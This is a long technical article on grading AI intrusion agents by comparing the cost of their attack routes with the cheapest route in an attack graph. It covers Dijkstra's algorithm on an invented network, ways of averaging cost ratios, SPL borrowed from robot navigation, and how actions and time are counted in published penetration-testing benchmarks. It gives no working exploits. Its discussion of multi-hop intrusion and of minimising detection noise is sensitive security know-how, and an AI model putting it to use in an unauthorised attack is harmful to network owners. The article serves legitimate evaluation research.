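# Measuring how close an AI intrusion agent's route comes to the cheapest one

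## Attack graphs, routes and the cheapest route

An AI intrusion agent is a program that tries to break into a computer network and chooses its own steps. Most current ones run on a large language model that reads the output of one command and writes the next. *Shell or Nothing* (2025), which presents a benchmark and an agent, describes full autonomy as planning, executing and adapting each step without a human. Penetration testing is the lawful form of intrusion, in which a system's owner authorises a controlled attack to find its weak points. Evaluators test agents on such attacks partly to see whether they could take over that work, and partly to see how much a model would help a criminal.

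Besides recording whether an agent reaches its goal, an evaluation can measure its efficiency by dividing the cost of its route by the cost of the cheapest route through the same network. An agent that used 18 actions where 6 would have been enough scores 3, and one that wasted none scores 1. The calculation requires an attack graph, which maps every step open to an attacker in the network, and a cost for each step. The costs are harder to set, because a step takes actions, minutes and skill and risks setting off an alarm, and these do not rise and fall together.

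Evaluators run the tests on purpose-built networks, often called cyber ranges. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a cyber range as an interactive network environment for carrying out and checking attacks, and calls it multi-hop when the attacker must use a foothold on one machine to reach machines in another part of the network. The paper's own ranges have three tiers with one vulnerable machine in each, so a complete attack is an entry and two further hops. They also contain a varying number of other machines around the path. The later hops add difficulty, as between 24.5% and 47.0% of runs that captured the entry machine still failed to finish the attack.

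### What the nodes, edges and weights stand for

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, describes combinations of exploits as the typical way into a network (an exploit is a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw). A list of weak machines therefore gives a defender little information. An attack graph shows how the flaws connect. It is a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) with one-way arrows (edges) between them.

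Most later work builds on the attack graph defined in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, Sandia National Laboratories, 1998). Each node is a stage of the attack, defined by which machine the attacker is on, with what level of user access, and what the attack has changed so far. One machine can therefore appear as several nodes, since having an ordinary account on a mail server is a different stage from having an administrator's account on it. An edge is a change from one node to another caused by a single action, taken either by the attacker or by an unwitting helper, such as an employee who opens a booby-trapped program. A route is a sequence of edges from the starting node to the goal.

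Their system would generate the graph from a library of attack templates and the conditions each one requires, a configuration file for the network, and a profile of the attacker. It would start at the goal, find templates that end there, add the positions those templates start from, and repeat the search from each new position. Because the attacker's profile is an input, the same network yields different graphs for a novice and for an expert with a toolkit. For an AI agent, the profile would have to list the tools that the evaluators installed for it.

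Each edge then gets an edge weight, the cost of taking it. Phillips and Swiler allow the weight to be a probability of success, an average time to succeed, or a level of cost or effort. The preprint, Swiler and Phillips (1998), includes only success probability and attacker cost, and the published version adds average time. The weight of a route is the sum of its edge weights. Probabilities multiply along a route, so each is converted to its negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For example, two steps that succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.5 succeed together with probability 0.4, and their weights, 0.223 and 0.693, add up to 0.916, the negative logarithm of 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the steps succeed or fail independently of each other.

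The 1998 paper also raises a problem that anyone grading an agent this way faces, which is that an edge can carry several weights at once. In its example, an attacker wants to keep both cost and the chance of detection low.

### From a measure of the network to a measure of the attacker

Phillips and Swiler meant the graph for defenders. An administrator could add a new firewall to the configuration file, run the calculation again and see whether the total weight of the cheapest route had risen. This use makes the cheapest route a security metric, and it had critics from the start. Phillips and Swiler cite experiments by Ortalo and colleagues on a graph that covered 13 major UNIX vulnerabilities. Ortalo's group preferred to estimate mean effort, the average effort an attacker who cannot see the whole graph needs to get in. They could not always compute it, even for fairly small graphs. Phillips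 and Swiler themselves thought the weights would be too rough to trust a single cheapest route, so they proposed keeping every route within a set margin of the minimum.

Like Ortalo's attacker, an AI agent in a test starts without knowing the network and has to spend effort exploring it. The cheapest route assumes an attacker who already knows the network, so even an agent that makes good choices will normally use more effort than that route requires.

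Later work used routes to plan attacks as well as to rate networks. Enoch, Huang and colleagues (2020) noted in *HARMer* that an attack graph gives a set of possible paths without indicating which one an attacker would take. Their system selects a path by a security metric and then executes it, and they tested it on an enterprise network and on Amazon's cloud. Schwartz (2018) approached the same problem by trial and error in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*. In Schwartz's simulator, a learning agent earns the value of each machine it captures, minus a cost for each action. That cost can represent whatever the user wants to minimise, such as time, skill, money or noise (the evidence an action gives defenders). In the experiments, every scan and exploit had a cost of 1, so the agents were minimising the number of actions.

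Schwartz objected that attack graphs require complete knowledge of the network, which no real attacker has. The objection does not apply to grading, because the evaluators built the network and can know all of it. The reference graph is the evaluators' copy of the attack graph, which they do not show to the agent.

### A network with three routes

The network below is invented and small enough to check by hand. The attacker begins at *start* and wants to reach *goal*; the letters are positions in between. Each edge covers several actions, as it might in an evaluator's graph, so it is coarser than an edge in the 1998 definition. Difficulty and noise are in points on made-up scales.

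| Route | Edge | Actions | Minutes | Difficulty | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start–A | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | A–goal | 4 | 50 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | start–B | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | B–C | 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C–goal | 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | start–D | 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | D–E | 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | E–F | 4 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | F–goal | 4 | 15 | 2 | 1 |

The standard way to find the cheapest route is Dijkstra's algorithm, which bears the name of the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra and which Phillips and Swiler already recommended for attack graphs. It keeps, for every position, the lowest cost found so far of getting there from the start. At each step it takes the position with the lowest such figure among those still open, declares the figure final, and checks whether going on from there gives any neighbour a lower figure than it had. It stops when the goal's figure is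 final. With actions as the weight, the run goes like this:

| Step | Position made final | Its cost in actions | What this adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0 | A at 2, B at 3, D at 3 |
| 2 | A | 2 | goal at 6, by way of A |
| 3 | B | 3 | C at 7 |
| 4 | D | 3 | E at 6 |
| 5 | goal | 6 | finished |

The goal's total came from A, and A's came from the start, so Route 1 is the cheapest route by actions, with a total of 6. After step 4 the goal and E are tied at 6, but it doesn't matter which the algorithm takes first, because taking E first would only set F's total to 10. The algorithm never has to explore beyond C. It can safely ignore the rest because any other route to the goal would pass through a position whose total is already 6 or more, and with no negative weights, further edges cannot lower the total.

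With only nine edges, Dijkstra's algorithm is unnecessary because adding up the columns gives the same answer. It becomes useful when routes share positions. For example, ten layers of three positions each, with an edge from every position to every position in the next layer, make 59,049 routes from start to goal but only 87 edges. Dijkstra's algorithm examines each edge at most once.

| | Actions | Minutes | Difficulty | Noise |
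|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | **6** | 60 | **7** | 12 |
| Route 2 | 11 | **30** | 9 | 9 |
| Route 3 | 14 | 45 | 8 | **4** |

When the same procedure minimizes minutes, it finds the route through B and C, which takes 30 minutes. When it minimizes noise, it finds the route through D, E and F, which has a total noise of 4. Route 1 has the fewest actions and the lowest difficulty, but its last edge is a single job that takes 50 minutes and makes a lot of noise. An agent that followed Route 1 without wasting an action would use the minimum number of actions but take twice the minimum time and make three times the minimum noise.

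The numbers are made up, but the split between actions and minutes is plausible. In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) asked an agent to find a remote-login service on a network, a task they knew how to solve in three or four commands. The agent found it with a scan that ran for about an hour.

### Whether anyone computes the ratio

Evaluations of these agents report success rates and raw resource use. According to the survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), the main measure is usually the task completion rate, and many studies add pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) also reports seconds to solution, dollars spent on the model and the number of tool calls. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) reports tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved challenge, with spending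 capped at $0.75 per challenge. *ZERO-APT* (2026) counts rounds and the share of steps that repeat an earlier action. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) takes decisions, tokens, cost and wall-clock time from the logs, but it accepts any valid route and scores how far the agent got. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a module that predicts promising next steps cut the average number of rounds by about 33% on solved medium tasks and 48% on solved hard ones, without changing which tasks the agent could solve. That compares two versions of an agent, so it doesn't show how close the faster one is to the minimum. Researchers on robot navigation routinely compare a robot's path with the shortest one, using a score called success weighted by path length. No published evaluation of an AI intrusion agent appears to make the equivalent comparison by dividing the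 agent's total by that of the cheapest route in an attack graph.

Some benchmarks already provide a reference route or its length, which is one of the two quantities the ratio needs. Gioacchini and colleagues list "gold steps" for each of their 33 tasks, the smallest number of commands in one possible efficient solution, ranging from 3 to 19. These numbers are very nearly a reference optimum for actions, but task developers supply them without a graph search to confirm them. The agents are scored on success rate and progress rate, the share of milestones reached. Jiang and colleagues have a working attack path for each of their 1,148 ranges but don't claim it is the only one. A cheaper route might exist, so dividing by the known path could give too high or too low a score to an agent that found a different one.

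Schwartz's thesis comes closer than any other work to measuring how near an agent's route is to the cheapest one, though only in simulation and with small learning agents that trained for two minutes on the same network they then attacked. It compares the agents' rewards with a theoretical best. Two target machines are worth 10 points each, and each action subtracts one point. An attacker has to exploit at least three machines to get both targets, so the best possible reward is 17. On the network that spans several sites, the best run of the neural-network agent earned 16, which means it took four actions where three would do, a ratio of about 1.3. The best run of an agent that acted at random earned −177, which means 197 actions. The thesis reports rewards, and the action counts and ratio here are calculated from them. *GAIL-PT* (2022), also on reinforcement learning, uses an optimal path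 to measure how fast an agent learns, by counting the rounds of training it needs before it finds that path.

Of the current benchmarks, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private test for language models, comes nearest to measuring how close a route is to the cheapest one. It represents each scenario as an attack tree, a relative of the attack graph that branches from the goal into the ways of achieving it. Its published description lists "divergence from optimal decision policies" among the metrics but gives no formula or result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the divergence is a ratio, a difference or a count of wrong turns, or what the optimal policy minimises.

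Attack graphs are becoming easier to produce. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) reports a graph that reaches the goal for each of 54 web challenges, although on average 83.9% of the paths in a graph used exploits that the challenge did not intend. These graphs are meant to guide the agent during the attack. An evaluator who wanted to grade the agent with them would have to withhold them from the agent and check which unintended paths work, because a single path that doesn't work could set the minimum too low.

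## How the cost ratio is defined and averaged

Three figures compare an agent's charged cost with the reference optimum. The charged cost is the total counted against the agent for the run, including failed attempts and detours. The reference optimum is the cost of the cheapest route under a stated edge weight. The cost ratio is the charged cost divided by the reference optimum, so 1 is optimal and larger values are worse. The inverse cost ratio is its reciprocal, so 1 is still optimal but wasteful runs score closer to 0. The excess cost is the charged cost minus the reference optimum, in the original unit, so an optimal run scores 0.

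Suppose an agent, X, attacks the invented network, which has three routes. It takes Route 1, fails once and has to try again. It uses 9 actions and 75 minutes and makes 18 points of noise. Without the failure, the same route would have taken 6 actions and 60 minutes and made 12 points of noise.

| Agent X | Actions | Minutes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged cost | 9 | 75 | 18 |
| Reference optimum | 6 | 30 | 4 |
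| Cost ratio | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Inverse cost ratio | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Excess cost | 3 | 45 | 14 |

The ratio doesn't reflect the size of the task. An agent that takes 6 actions where 3 would do and one that takes 60 where 30 would do both have a ratio of 2, though the first took 3 extra actions and the second took 30. The excess gives the extra amount but not the size of the task, so 3 extra actions look the same on a three-action task as on a thirty-action one. It also has a unit, so X's 3 extra actions can't be added to its 45 extra minutes. The inverse is easy to read because it has fixed limits, but it crowds bad runs together near zero. For example, ratios of 10 and 20 become 0.10 and 0.05.

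In Schwartz's experiments, the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward equals the number of actions it took beyond the minimum. This gap was 1 for the neural-network agent's best run and 194 for the random agent's.

### Route choice and execution

X's waste has two sources. Route 1 is noisy even when nothing goes wrong on it, and then something did go wrong. An evaluator can separate these by splitting the ratio into two factors, with the clean cost of the route that the agent took as the middle term:

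cost ratio = (clean cost of the route ÷ reference optimum) × (charged cost ÷ clean cost of the route)

The clean cost cancels when the factors are multiplied, so their product always equals the original ratio. For intrusion agents, both the ratio and the split are only proposals.

| Agent X | Route choice | Execution | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 6/6 = 1 | 9/6 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minutes | 60/30 = 2 | 75/60 = 1.25 | 2.5 |
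| Noise | 12/4 = 3 | 18/12 = 1.5 | 4.5 |

X took the route with the fewest actions, so all of its excess actions came from the failed attempt. Its choice of route added more noise than the failed attempt did. Training X to retry less would lower its noise ratio from 4.5 to 3 at best, and any further reduction would require a different route.

Real runs include detours, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which route the agent took. One workable rule is to start at the goal and trace back through the log, position by position, to the access that made each capture possible. All actions off that path then count as execution. For example, an agent that explored the edge from *start* to B, abandoned it and then completed Route 1 without a mistake would also take 9 actions, and its split by actions would be 1 × 1.5, the same as X's. The execution factor therefore combines failed attempts,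 abandoned branches and necessary scanning, so even a very good agent will usually have a factor above 1.

For the same number of wasted actions, the execution factor is also smaller on a longer route. Suppose another agent chooses Route 3, which takes 14 actions without waste, and wastes 3 actions, as X did. Its execution factor is 17/14, or 1.21, while X's is 1.5. Excess cost avoids this distortion because it adds the route and execution parts. X's excess is 0 for the route plus 3 for execution, and the other agent's is 8 plus 3.

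### When the denominator matters

Dividing by the reference optimum doesn't change how agents rank on a single task, because every agent's cost gets the same divisor. A machine-by-machine comparison therefore doesn't need a graph. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) makes such a comparison on target machines where a baseline agent sent the language model between 112 and 165 queries per machine. The study's own agent needed 50–70% fewer. This shows which agent used fewer queries, but not whether the remaining 34 to 82 are close to the minimum or several times more than necessary.

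The denominator helps in judging how good a result is and in pooling tasks of different sizes. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) used one for both reasons in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, a paper on robot navigation. They decided against scoring robots by their average time on successful runs. They argued that this average doesn't show how well a robot could have done unless the best and worst possible averages are known, and that a dataset with larger buildings produces longer times whatever the robot does. Instead, they compare the robot's time with the fastest possible time for the same trip.

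To compare agents as they would arrive on a network, tools included, an evaluator must use the same optimum as the denominator for every agent. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) describes a similar problem in processor design. Some studies divide a design's speed with several cores running by its own speed with one core. A design that is faster in both conditions can then score lower, because it reaches a bottleneck sooner and gains less from the extra cores. Intrusion evaluators would run into the same problem if they recomputed the optimum for each agent's toolkit. Suppose one agent's tools allow a 4-action route and it takes 6 actions, while another's tools allow nothing shorter than 9 and it takes 9. Their ratios are 1.5 and 1, so the second agent gets the better score despite taking three more actions. Those ratios do describe how well each agent used its own tools.

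### How an average can reverse the order

The table uses several averages to compare two invented agents on two tasks. The uneven agent solves one task in the minimum number of actions and takes three times the minimum on the other, so its ratios are 1 and 3. The steady agent has a ratio of 1.8 on both. In the last two rows, the figure is the agent's total number of actions divided by the sum of the two minimums, which requires knowing the size of each task.

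| Way of pooling the two tasks | Uneven agent | Steady agent | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 2.00 | 1.80 | Steady |
| Arithmetic mean of the inverse ratios | 0.67 | 0.56 | Uneven |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 1.73 | 1.80 | Uneven |
| Total cost ÷ total optimum, optima 5 and 10 | 35/15 = 2.33 | 27/15 = 1.80 | Steady |
| Total cost ÷ total optimum, optima 10 and 5 | 25/15 = 1.67 | 27/15 = 1.80 | Uneven |

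The agents did the same things in every row. Averaging the ratio and averaging its inverse rank them differently because the inverse shrinks the differences between bad results. Compared with the steady agent, the uneven one is 0.8 better on one task and 1.2 worse on the other in plain ratios, but 0.44 better and only 0.22 worse in inverse ratios. An evaluator who averages inverses is therefore more lenient towards an occasional very wasteful run, perhaps without intending to be.

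Computer architects have debated such averages for decades, since they rate machines by running times on a set of test programs and often divide those times by a reference machine's. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* values, should be used instead. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), which applies the argument to leaderboards for language models, keeps the geometric mean for normalized ratios but recommends the harmonic mean for rates. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the values' reciprocals. Treating the inverse cost ratio as a rate and taking its harmonic mean gives 0.5 for the uneven agent and 0.56 for the steady one, which puts the steady agent ahead again. These figures are 1 divided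 by the arithmetic means in the table's top row.

The case for the geometric mean is that the reference optima drop out when comparing two agents that solved the same tasks. The geometric mean of a set of fractions equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by that of the denominators, and here the denominators are the same for both agents. With optima of 5 and 10, the uneven agent took 5 and 30 actions and the steady one took 9 and 18. The geometric means of these action counts are 12.2 and 12.7, in the same proportion as the mean ratios of 1.73 and 1.80.

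With the geometric mean, a mistake in the reference graph cannot change the order of the agents. Suppose the evaluators discover that the task with the lower optimum can be done in 3 actions, not 5. The uneven agent's ratios become 1.67 and 3, with an arithmetic mean of 2.33. The steady agent's become 3 and 1.8, with an arithmetic mean of 2.40. By the arithmetic mean, the correction moves the steady agent from ahead to behind, though neither agent did anything new. Both geometric means rise by the same factor, so the uneven agent stays ahead.

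It does so despite taking 35 actions to the steady agent's 27, which is the drawback of this method. Nematallah resolves the conflict by asking what the average is for. Sometimes an average estimates a typical value, as when an experimenter repeats a noisy measurement. An average used for ranking is a score, and it has to rise and fall with the quantity one wants to minimise. The arithmetic mean of the costs is right if saving one action is worth the same on every task, and the geometric mean is right if a 10% saving should count equally on every task, long or short. An evaluator who has to pay for the runs cares about the total. One who wants to know how well an agent finds routes through networks in general should prefer the geometric mean of the ratios, because there is no reason to let the largest network dominate.

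Nematallah also objects to dividing by a baseline at all when measuring performance, calling it "unnecessary at best". The algebra supports this objection when agents are ranked on a common set of tasks. The objection is weaker when the ratio is used to judge an agent's absolute level of performance, because no average of raw action counts, geometric or otherwise, shows how far an agent is from the minimum.

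### Runs that never reach the goal

A failed run has no meaningful cost ratio, because the agent never reached the goal and its total cost depends on when it gave up or when the evaluators stopped it. Leaving failed runs out of the average favours agents that finish only the easy tasks.

The closest published measure to the cost ratio for language-model agents comes from web browsing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. They divided the number of steps an agent took by the number a human annotator needed, and averaged the result over the tasks that the agent completed. OpenAI's Operator scored 2.6 and the other agents about 1.0, so Operator was by far the most wasteful by this measure. It also completed 61% of the tasks, while four of the other five completed about 30%. Success rates fell steeply between tasks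 that took the annotator five steps or fewer and those that took eleven or more, so the weaker agents' averages rest largely on short tasks. The averages also omit failed tasks, on which three of the six agents, including Operator, took nearly twice as many steps as on successful ones. Differences in which tasks the agents completed may not fully explain Operator's higher ratio, though. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56% of the tasks with a ratio of about 1.0, so an agent could succeed nearly as often as Operator without its long explorations.

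Wang and colleagues report the number of rounds agents used in penetration testing on web challenges, separately for successes and failures. A round is one cycle of the agent reading its context, acting and recording the result. They allowed 40 rounds per task and ran every agent on the same language model. The last column below, calculated from their figures, spreads the rounds used in failures over the successes. It equals the average rounds per success plus the product of the average rounds per failure and the number of failures per success.

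| Agent | Tasks solved | Rounds per success | Rounds per failure | All rounds per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest (the study's own) | 88.2% | 7 | 34 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 12 | 26 | 49 |
| Pentest-R1 | 35.3% | 20 | 40 | 93 |
| VulnBot | 44.1% | 23.6 | 32.8 | 65 |

Pentest-R1 looks more efficient than VulnBot when only successes count, but much less so once failures are included, because it used all 40 rounds whenever it failed. Claude Code stays ahead of both, but it stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds on the hard tasks and solved none of them, whereas VulnBot solved a quarter. An agent that gives up early on hard tasks uses few rounds on its failures, so adding those rounds to the total for its successes does not fully correct for avoiding them.

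Comparing agents within one difficulty level only partly corrects for differences in which tasks they solved. Claude Code used fewer rounds than VulnBot on easy successes (10.2 against 23.4) and on medium ones (16.4 against 26.3), so its low average does not come only from solving easier tasks. But averages within a level still count only successes. VulnBot's successes took 26.3 rounds on medium tasks but 20.7 on hard ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it solves a hard task only when it finds the right path quickly. Slower attempts reach the limit and are left out of the average.

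Another remedy is to compare two agents only on tasks that both solved. The geometric mean keeps its useful property there, since the optima are the same for both agents. But the set of shared tasks shrinks with every agent added to the comparison, and the hard tasks are lost first. With Claude Code in the group, no hard task from these tests would remain.

### Success weighted by path length

Robot navigation gives a failed run a score of zero. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out the recommendations of a working group whose members wanted one main measure for comparing robots that find their way through buildings. They proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

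SPL = (1/N) × the sum, over all N runs, of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

For each run, S is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if not, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p is the length of the robot's path. For a successful run, the fraction is the inverse cost ratio with distance as the cost. The inverse is used because a failed run can be given the lowest score, 0, whereas the plain ratio has no highest value to assign to a failure.

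The denominator is the larger of p and ℓ, so no run can score above 1, even when the robot's measured path is shorter than the reference. The cap hides such results, which should prompt a check of the reference or the measurements. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), for example, uses SPL on 180 tasks in the video game Minecraft, with reference paths from a search over a graph of approximate movements. It records the agent's position about once a second, which can miss movement in between, so a measured path may be too short. An evaluator of intrusion agents who wants the capped score should also keep the uncapped ratios of the agent's cost to the reference cost, since a ratio below 1 means that the reference graph lacks a route or overestimates the cost of one.

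Anderson and colleagues illustrate the measure with three cases. A robot that always takes the best path but succeeds in only half its runs has an SPL of 0.5. A robot that succeeds every time but travels twice the necessary distance also scores 0.5, and one that succeeds half the time at twice the distance scores 0.25. SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average capped inverse ratio of the successful runs. An agent that gets into every test network by a route twice as long as necessary and one that gets into half of them by the best route would therefore both score 0.5, though they pose very different threats. Reporting the success rate and the average inverse ratio side by side would show the difference and add only one column.

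The working group called SPL "a rather stringent measure" and expected 0.5 to be a good level for a robot in a reasonably complex building it had not seen before. That was a judgement about robots in 2018, and nothing supports applying the number to computer networks, where scans and failed exploits count toward the total as well as the route. The group's suggestion to calibrate by measuring the SPL of human subjects on each dataset does apply to networks. Skilled human testers attacking the same network without its graph would show what is achievable there. The group also suggested publishing the distribution of the inverse ratios next to the average, which would have shown the difference between the uneven agent and the steady one.

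SPL is still widely used. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a key metric because it covers both success and efficiency. SPL's faults are well known in the field, and *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) collects them for newcomers.

One fault of SPL is its high variance. Batra and colleagues imagine many nearly identical runs in which the robot stops sometimes just inside the success zone and sometimes just outside it, so each score is either zero or fairly high. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p* and earns the same inverse ratio *c* whenever it does, the variance of one score is p(1 − p)c², and averaging N independent runs divides this by N. With a success rate of 0.5, an inverse ratio of 0.8 and 33 tasks, the number in AutoPenBench, the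 standard error is about 0.07. An agent whose true SPL is 0.40 would then score outside the range from 0.33 to 0.47 in about a third of such tests. Intrusion agents' scores have the same problem, because an agent either captures the goal or doesn't. Reporting the success rate and the inverse ratio separately also helps here, since in the imagined case all the variation comes from the success rate and the inverse ratio of the successes is constant.

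SPL also gives every failed run a score of zero, whether the robot travels 30 metres and stops a step too early or never moves. *Teledrive* (2024), on a robot for remote presence, describes a variant called SoftSPL that replaces success with progress, defined as 1 minus *d* / max(ℓ, *d*), where *d* is the distance still to go. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses SoftSPL to measure how well a robot navigates even in runs that fail.

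SoftSPL can be adapted to an attack graph by making *d* the cheapest remaining cost to the goal, but it gives odd results. On the invented network, with actions as the cost, an agent that stops at E has covered two of Route 3's four edges. Its progress is still zero, because it needs 8 more actions and Route 1 takes only 6 from the start. An agent that stops at F needs 4 more actions, so its progress is 0.33, but it has already taken 10, which lowers its SoftSPL to 0.2. An agent that quits at A after 2 actions is equally far from the goal but scores 0.33, because the cap prevents any penalty for so short a run. The measure thus rewards quitting early and gives the agent at E no credit for being halfway along the quietest route in the network. AutoPenBench's progress rate, which counts milestones, is a cruder form of partial credit that avoids both problems.

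Batra and colleagues note that SPL does not penalize a robot for turning on the spot to look around, because turning does not lengthen its path. Yokoyama and colleagues similarly report that SPL did not reflect the speed advantage of robots that steer through curves over robots that stop to turn, while their time-based version did. In an intrusion, scanning and reading files are like turning on the spot, because they teach the agent about the network without moving it to a new position. If evaluators add up only the edges the agent crossed, it could scan for hours without raising its total. Charged cost as defined here includes reconnaissance.

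The remaining fault appears when tasks differ in length. Batra and colleagues observe that a robot can wander more on a long path than on a short one and still score well. They conclude that SPL cannot be used to compare datasets, or parts of a dataset, whose shortest paths differ greatly in length. On AutoPenBench, one wasted command gives a ratio of 1.33 on the shortest task, which takes 3 commands, and 1.05 on the longest, which takes 19. If an agent adds the same ten-command survey to the start of every attack and otherwise makes no mistakes, its ratios on these tasks are 4.3 and 1.5. Longer attacks also offer more chances to fail, so the bias may not always favour them. Evaluators can avoid it by comparing agents on the same tasks and reporting ratios separately for tasks with short and long optimal routes.

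A limit on the length of a run makes the unevenness worse. Under a uniform limit of 40 rounds, a task with a minimum of 4 rounds can have a ratio as high as 10, while a task with a minimum of 20 cannot have one above 2, because any slower run counts as a failure. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), a study of robots that must find an object and answer a question about it, sets the budget for each run at three times the reference length. If evaluators measure the budget and the cost in the same unit, every task has the same maximum ratio of 3. They would still record a run as a failure if it needed four times the minimum to succeed, so a published ratio should be accompanied by the budget.

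## Action count and wall-clock time as edge weights

An evaluator can compute two edge weights, action count and elapsed time, from the commands and timestamps in a run's log. Difficulty and noise require a judgement about each step. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as one action, and whether the time a model spends composing its next command is part of the attack.

### What counts as one action

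Evaluators can count actions in four units. A graph edge is one change of position in the reference graph. A command is a single instruction to a program such as a network scanner. A tool call is one request from the language model to the software around it, which can carry one command or a long script. A model turn is one reply from the model, which may contain several tool calls or none.

Three invented agents each take Route 1 of the example network without a mistake. The route has two edges and takes six actions, and each action here is one command.

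| How the agent works | Edges | Commands | Tool calls | Model turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command at a time | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All commands for an edge sent together, in separate calls | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| One script for each edge | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

All three agents do the same things to the network, but counting tool calls makes the scripting agent look three times as efficient as the others. Dividing its 2 calls by a reference optimum of 6 commands gives 0.33, which should be impossible because no route can be shorter than the optimum. The agent's total and the reference optimum therefore have to use the same unit.

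A common unit isn't enough for tool calls and model turns. An attacker who already knows the network, as the reference route assumes, could put all six commands in one script. The reference optimum would then be a single call on every network, and the cost ratio would be the agent's number of calls. Evaluators could limit each call to one command, but that would prevent the agent from using scripting, a legitimate skill. They could also count the commands inside scripts, but then a loop that requests a thousand web pages would count as one command or a thousand, depending on how the agent wrote it.

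Evaluators could take the unit of action from the attack graph. The attack templates behind the graph already divide an attack into steps, so each attempt at a step could count as one action, however the agent packaged it. But a person or a program would have to match each log to the templates, and scanning would need templates of its own.

Published action counts can treat different actions as equal. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* reports an average of 25.1 tool calls per challenge. The agent that attacks the test challenges has one tool that runs a shell command and another that runs a Python program, so a one-line request counts the same as a program of any length.

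*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) measures the same runs in several units. Its agent attacked a practice network built on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and machines. A planner running on OpenAI's o1 chooses a task, and an executor running on the cheaper GPT-4o has up to ten rounds to carry it out. Each executor round is one model call, which can issue several commands to run in parallel, or none. Happe and Cito ran the agent six times, for two hours each. The table compares two runs that each ended with one compromised account. Its last three rows are calculated from the published averages and percentages.

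| | Run 4 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner rounds | 61 | 66 |
| Executor rounds | about 345 | about 274 |
| Commands | about 334 | about 252 |
| Commands without an obvious error | about 228 | about 165 |

Run 6 used 8% more planner rounds than run 4, but run 4 used 33% more commands. Both runs used the full two hours, so wall-clock time doesn't distinguish them.

Across all six runs, a planner round contained an average of 4.73 executor rounds and 4.63 commands. Happe and Cito conclude from these similar figures that parallel commands were uncommon. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an executor that finishes its task uses its last round to write a summary and issues no command. If every task ended that way, 3.73 working rounds would have produced the 4.63 commands, or about 1.2 per round. That is still little parallel work, but an agent that often issued parallel commands could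 use fewer rounds without doing less to the network.

The same logs show that mistakes can make up much of an action count. On average, 35.9% of the commands were invalid. Some lacked a required option or included one that didn't exist, and the tool rejected them immediately. Others passed the tool's own checks but made no sense, such as those with a password hash in the wrong format. These often produced what looked like network errors, which misled the agent. All invalid commands add to the action count, though some helped the agent. One wrong option happened to make a tool print its help page, from which the agent worked out the correct command. It had to work this out again on later tasks, because the executor starts each one with an empty memory.

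An action count also depends on what the evaluators asked for. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six pairings of a model with agent software on real web applications and eight simulated company networks. Their prompt for the company networks gives the agent a budget of 500 rounds with the instruction "Use as much of it as possible." They also ask the agent to compromise as many machines as it can, so there is no single goal at which to stop counting. An agent that followed these instructions would have a high count by design, although it could end a run early if it believed it had finished. Those runs therefore don't test how economically an agent works.

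To calculate the ratio of an agent's actions or time to the minimum needed, an evaluator has to name one goal, tell the agent that efficiency matters, and stop counting when the agent reaches the goal. Stopping the count at that point is practical, since Jiang and colleagues' checking software records the turn at which the agent first captured each of the three target machines in a range. The differences between those turns also give the number of turns each hop took, which can be used as its edge weight.

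### Where the minutes go

The wall-clock time of an agent's run is the time from its start to its end. It consists of thinking time, while the model generates its next reply; tool time, while a tool runs; and waiting time, while nothing useful happens on the agent's side.

Model calls can take the largest share of wall-clock time. In the Active Directory runs, the planner made two calls per round, one to update the plan (56 seconds on average) and one to choose the next task (33 seconds). Over the 274 planner rounds in the six runs, these calls took about 407 of the 720 minutes, not counting the executor's calls. A faster model would eliminate most of that time even if the agent made exactly the same choices.

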